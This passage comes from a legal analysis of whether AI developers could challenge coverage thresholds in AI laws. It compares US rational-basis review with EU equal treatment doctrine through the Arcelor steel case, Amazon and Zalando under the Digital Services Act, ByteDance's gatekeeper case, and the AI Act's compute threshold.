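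In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) claimed that Colorado's AI law violated equal protection, but the claim concerned race and sex, not which firms the law covered. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on the claim.

### Lawful and fair

If A sues over SB 53's revenue threshold and loses, the courts will not have found the law fair, though California may be tempted to say they have. In the cable case, Thomas wrote that equal protection gives judges no licence to assess the "wisdom, fairness, or logic" of legislators' choices. Douglas, quoting an earlier chief justice, wrote that people with complaints about bad laws should go to the polls.

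There are good reasons for this restraint. Judges know little about AI, federal judges are unelected, and courts would have to hold many trials if every company just above a threshold could demand one. But the restraint also lets a law survive for a reason that had nothing to do with why it was passed. SCOCAblog's *California's rational basis has lost its bite* criticizes judges for assuming the lawful purpose that a challenger is trying to dispute. It argues that California's courts should revive a stricter test under the state constitution, which would let them examine a law's actual purpose.

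A was asking legislators for a relevant reason for exempting B. In the cable case, the agency that enforced the law could not think of a reason, and the Supreme Court gave the operators one nine years after Congress passed the law.

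## Equal treatment in European Union law

In the European Union, the legislature has to give the court a reason for an exemption and some evidence for that reason, whereas American judges can uphold one for a reason that nobody had in mind when the law passed. A covered firm can rely on the principle of equal treatment, a general principle of EU law that also appears in Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The principle, which like the American test makes no reference to blame, forbids legislators to treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without objective justification.

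### The steelmakers' complaint

The leading case on regulating only some of those who contribute to a danger is the European Court of Justice's *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008). From 2005, the EU's emissions trading scheme required certain industrial installations to surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. National governments gave out most of the allowances free. Operators could sell any allowances they did not need, but had to buy more if they emitted more than their allocation, with a penalty of €100 for each tonne they failed to cover.

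The scheme applied to steel but not to aluminium or plastics, which cause the same emissions and compete with steel for some uses. Arcelor and other steelmakers asked the French authorities to repeal the rule that applied the scheme to them, and sued when they got no answer. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected their other arguments but thought their equality argument raised a real problem. It referred that question to the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

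The Court first asked whether the industries were comparable, which depends mainly on the purpose of the law. The scheme was meant to help prevent dangerous climate change, and greenhouse gases contribute to climate change whichever industry emits them, so the Court found the industries comparable. The EU institutions objected that the steel industry emitted far more than the others, but the Court replied that the amount emitted wasn't essential to comparability and that competition between the industries wasn't decisive either.

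This approach makes the first step fairly easy for a covered AI developer, A. Under a law against catastrophic risk, A and its exempt rival B would probably be comparable if both firms' models could contribute to a catastrophe, even if A's was more likely to. A wouldn't have to prove they were equally to blame. If B were just as reckless but its model were too weak to hurt anyone, equal blame wouldn't make the firms comparable.

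The steelmakers also had to show that the difference in treatment put them at a disadvantage. The institutions argued that the exempt industries would have to cut emissions too, under national measures that might cost them more. The Court held that national measures outside EU law couldn't offset the disadvantage, and that a legal burden counts as a disadvantage even if it doesn't leave a firm poorer. So EU legislators couldn't defend exempting B merely by saying that B's victims could sue it for negligence in a national court.

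The case therefore depended on whether the difference in treatment was justified. Such a difference must rest on an objective and reasonable criterion, meaning it must serve a lawful aim of the legislation and be proportionate to that aim. For example, a shortage of auditors might justify exempting small developers from audits, but also exempting them from incident reporting would go further than the shortage required.

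#### The figures

The institutions said that the scheme was new and complex, and that too many participants could have disrupted it at the start. Legislators had begun with about 10,000 installations, which produced nearly half of the EU's carbon dioxide. They had chosen industries partly by their direct emissions, using a report with these figures:

| Industry | Carbon dioxide, million tonnes a year | In the original scheme? |
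|---|---|---|
| Steel | 174.8 | Yes |
| Chemicals, including plastics | 26.2 | No |
| Non-ferrous metals, including aluminium | 16.2 | No |
| Pulp and paper | 10.6 | Yes |

For chemicals, the Court relied mainly on the administrative burden. The industry had about 34,000 installations, so including them all would have more than quadrupled the size of the scheme. The steelmakers sensibly suggested including only the biggest polluters, citing data showing that 96 chemical facilities produced nearly 59 per cent of the industry's emissions. But one facility can contain several installations, and the Court said the data didn't show how many these 96 had.

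That answer is rather harsh on the steelmakers. Even if each facility had contained 20 installations, the scheme would have covered only 1,920 more installations, not 34,000. The Court had also said that the legislature had to prove its justification, yet the steelmakers lost because of a gap in the data.

For aluminium, the Court found that the exemption was justified because non-ferrous metals emitted 16.2 million tonnes, far less than steel's 174.8 million. It let legislators ignore indirect emissions, such as those from generating the electricity that aluminium smelters use. The steelmakers had pointed out that the scheme included paper, which emitted less than non-ferrous metals. A papermaker might have had a better case than they did. The Court didn't discuss paper in its findings, though it said that legislators could choose by industry and didn't have to set an emissions threshold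 for each one.

#### A first stage that had to lead somewhere

The Court allowed legislators to introduce a complex system step by step, provided that they chose the first industries by objective criteria, based on the technical and scientific information available at the time. They also had to review the coverage at reasonable intervals, consider everyone's interests, and avoid results that were manifestly less appropriate than those of other suitable measures.

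The exemptions proved temporary. In January 2008, eleven months before the judgment, the European Commission had proposed adding aluminium, other non-ferrous metals and the chemical industry. A 2009 directive brought in these metals and many basic chemicals from 2013. It covered producers of bulk organic chemicals only if they could make more than 100 tonnes a day, so legislators eventually used a size threshold for part of the chemical industry.

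ArcelorMittal, the company formed when Arcelor merged with a rival, also sued for damages. It claimed that steel was in a "unique lock-in situation" because it competed with industries outside the scheme. According to EUbusiness, the General Court, the EU's lower court, relied on the 2008 ruling to answer the equality argument.

### Large platforms and their smaller rivals

More recent cases concern thresholds like those in the AI laws. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of its population. These platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to elections, pay for an independent audit, and contribute to the cost of the Commission's supervision.

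Amazon challenged the threshold before the General Court in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). It argued that dangerous and counterfeit goods were more common on small marketplaces, which the extra duties didn't cover. This goes further than A's complaint, because Amazon claimed that the exempt firms were worse.

The judges rejected the argument on 19 November 2025. They said that where legislators have broad discretion, a distinction breaches equal treatment only if it is "arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate" for the law's purpose. A large marketplace can expose a significant part of the EU's population to illegal goods, so its risks differ in scale from a small one's. Suppose that 2 per cent of a small marketplace's one million users see a dangerous product, compared with 0.1 per cent of a large marketplace's 50 million. Each user of the small marketplace is 20 times as likely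 to see the product, but the large one exposes 50,000 people to it, compared with 20,000 on the small one.

Amazon also argued that large marketplaces were more careful because they had reputations to protect. The General Court replied that even if their checks had worked so far, these marketplaces could still expose many people to illegal content in future. A covered firm therefore can't defeat a threshold based on potential harm by pointing to its own good record, and presumably wouldn't gain much by showing that an exempt firm had done worse.

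The threshold of 45 million users also exempts a platform that reaches everyone in one small country, such as all nine million people in Austria. The judges thought such a platform was less likely to cause risks across the EU. They also accepted the exemption for retailers that sell only their own goods online. A retailer knows what it is selling, whereas a marketplace may spread other people's illegal content without knowing about it or being liable for it.

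Amazon objected to the burden itself as well as to the comparison with other firms. The judges agreed that the duties interfered with its freedom to conduct a business, but found this justified by the aim of protecting consumers. Amazon said that legislators could have used qualitative criteria, or let a platform above the threshold argue for an exemption. The judges answered that deciding cases individually would take longer and cost the Commission more, and that a milder alternative wasn't enough to make the law invalid.

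Zalando, a German fashion retailer, had lost a similar case on 3 September 2025. It sells both its own stock and other sellers' goods, and argued that only selling other sellers' goods made it a platform. It estimated from the value of those sellers' sales that about 30 million people used that part of the site. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in a press release that the Commission could count all 83 million users, because Zalando couldn't separate those who had seen other sellers' information from those who hadn't. Zalando's claim of unequal treatment failed for much the same reason as Amazon's. According to PPC Land's *Court upholds Zalando very large online platform status*, the judges stressed that marketplaces of this size could expose a substantial part of the population to dangerous or illegal products.

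Both companies appealed to the Court of Justice. Zalando filed its appeal on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Equal treatment isn't among the grounds listed in MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026), so Zalando's case may not produce a ruling on it. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February.

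### TikTok's request for an exception

The Digital Markets Act, which is meant to keep online markets open and fair, does let a company argue that it shouldn't be covered. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes all of these thresholds:

- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion
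- the same service in at least three member states
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, in each of the last three years

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, passed them all. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. The company tried to show that it was an exception, but the Commission rejected its arguments, and so did the General Court in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024).

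ByteDance said that its market value came mainly from China and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google, which had launched imitations of it. According to *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act* (Kroet, 2024), the judges answered that ByteDance's market value and TikTok's many EU users showed that the company had money and could earn more from those users. They said that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had quickly strengthened its position since then.

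ByteDance's equality claim concerned how the Commission applied the law, not where the thresholds fell. The company said the Commission had accepted "qualitative" arguments from other companies but not from it. The General Court replied that the Commission must judge each case on its own facts and isn't bound by its earlier decisions. Those decisions also concerned other kinds of service, and ByteDance hadn't explained why those services were comparable to a social network.

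ByteDance appealed, and on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, the judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and were expected to rule within months.

### What a developer would have to show under the AI Act

Suppose firm A has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and firm B has trained one with 9 × 10^24. Tests show that the two models are equally able to help someone make a biological weapon. Only firm A's model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

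A could ask the Commission for an exemption and then challenge a refusal in the General Court. It could argue, as Amazon did, that the threshold behind the decision was itself unlawful. If A won, the court would annul the decision. A might then escape the duties even though its model was dangerous, and the judgment wouldn't impose them on B.

A could probably show that the two firms were comparable, since the duties are meant to reduce systemic risk and both models create it. It could also show that it was at a disadvantage, because B would have some EU duties but not those on evaluating and securing models with systemic risk. It would then have to persuade the judges that separating the two firms at 10^25 operations was arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate.

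That would be difficult. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, and officials can apply the same figure to everyone. The AI Act's exemption procedure also provides the flexibility that Amazon wanted. The Commission could also tell A that the proper response to B's dangerous model is to designate that model.

In one respect, though, a compute threshold is harder to defend than a user threshold, because the number of users directly measures how many people a platform can reach, while compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. A could ask what evidence linked 10^25 operations to systemic risk. Legislators might answer that, when they adopted the Act in 2024, the most capable models generally took the most compute to train. Under the steel ruling, they only had to rely on the information available then.

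A's argument would get stronger if the threshold stayed the same while small models caught up. The Commission has the power to amend the threshold. If it made no serious attempt to review it for ten years, A could cite the European Court of Justice's requirement of review at reasonable intervals. But the steel judgment doesn't specify what should happen when legislators neglect that review, so A couldn't be sure of winning.

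The exemption procedure wouldn't help A much either, because A would have to show that its own model posed no systemic risk, and evidence about B is irrelevant to that. ByteDance's defeat also suggests that a developer would be unlikely to succeed by calling itself a challenger to bigger companies. A would have a better equality claim if the Commission had already exempted a third developer with the same type of model and the same test results, which would be a closer comparison than any ByteDance had.

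### The same law in Washington and Brussels

Suppose Congress and the EU each pass a law to prevent AI catastrophes. Each law requires a yearly outside audit of any developer with revenue above 500 million, in dollars or euros. Developer A has revenue of 510 million and Developer B has revenue of 490 million, but their models are equally dangerous.

In an American court, A would almost certainly lose under rational-basis review, because the government wouldn't need evidence for its reasons.

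A would probably lose in the EU as well, but there the legislature would have to explain why revenue was an objective criterion and give the judges enough information to check this. It might show that audits have high fixed costs and that there are too few qualified auditors to audit every developer. The small gap between A and B wouldn't by itself make the threshold arbitrary.

The EU legislature's burden is also lighter in practice than the steel ruling suggests. In Amazon's case, the judges said that legislators don't always need an impact assessment, and that mistakes in one don't by themselves make a law disproportionate. They repeatedly criticised Amazon for failing to support its claims with evidence.

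American and EU courts are more likely to reach different results if the exemption is odd. Suppose the law also exempts developers that sell mainly to carmakers, and nobody can say why. An American court could uphold the exemption by assuming that carmakers test their software carefully. An EU court should ask the legislature for an objective reason and supporting information. If there was no such reason, A would have a good chance of winning.

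The courts would also differ over an exemption that was reasonable at first. If the shortage of auditors ended after five years, Congress could still leave B exempt indefinitely, but the EU legislature would have to reconsider the exemption and would need a new reason to keep it.
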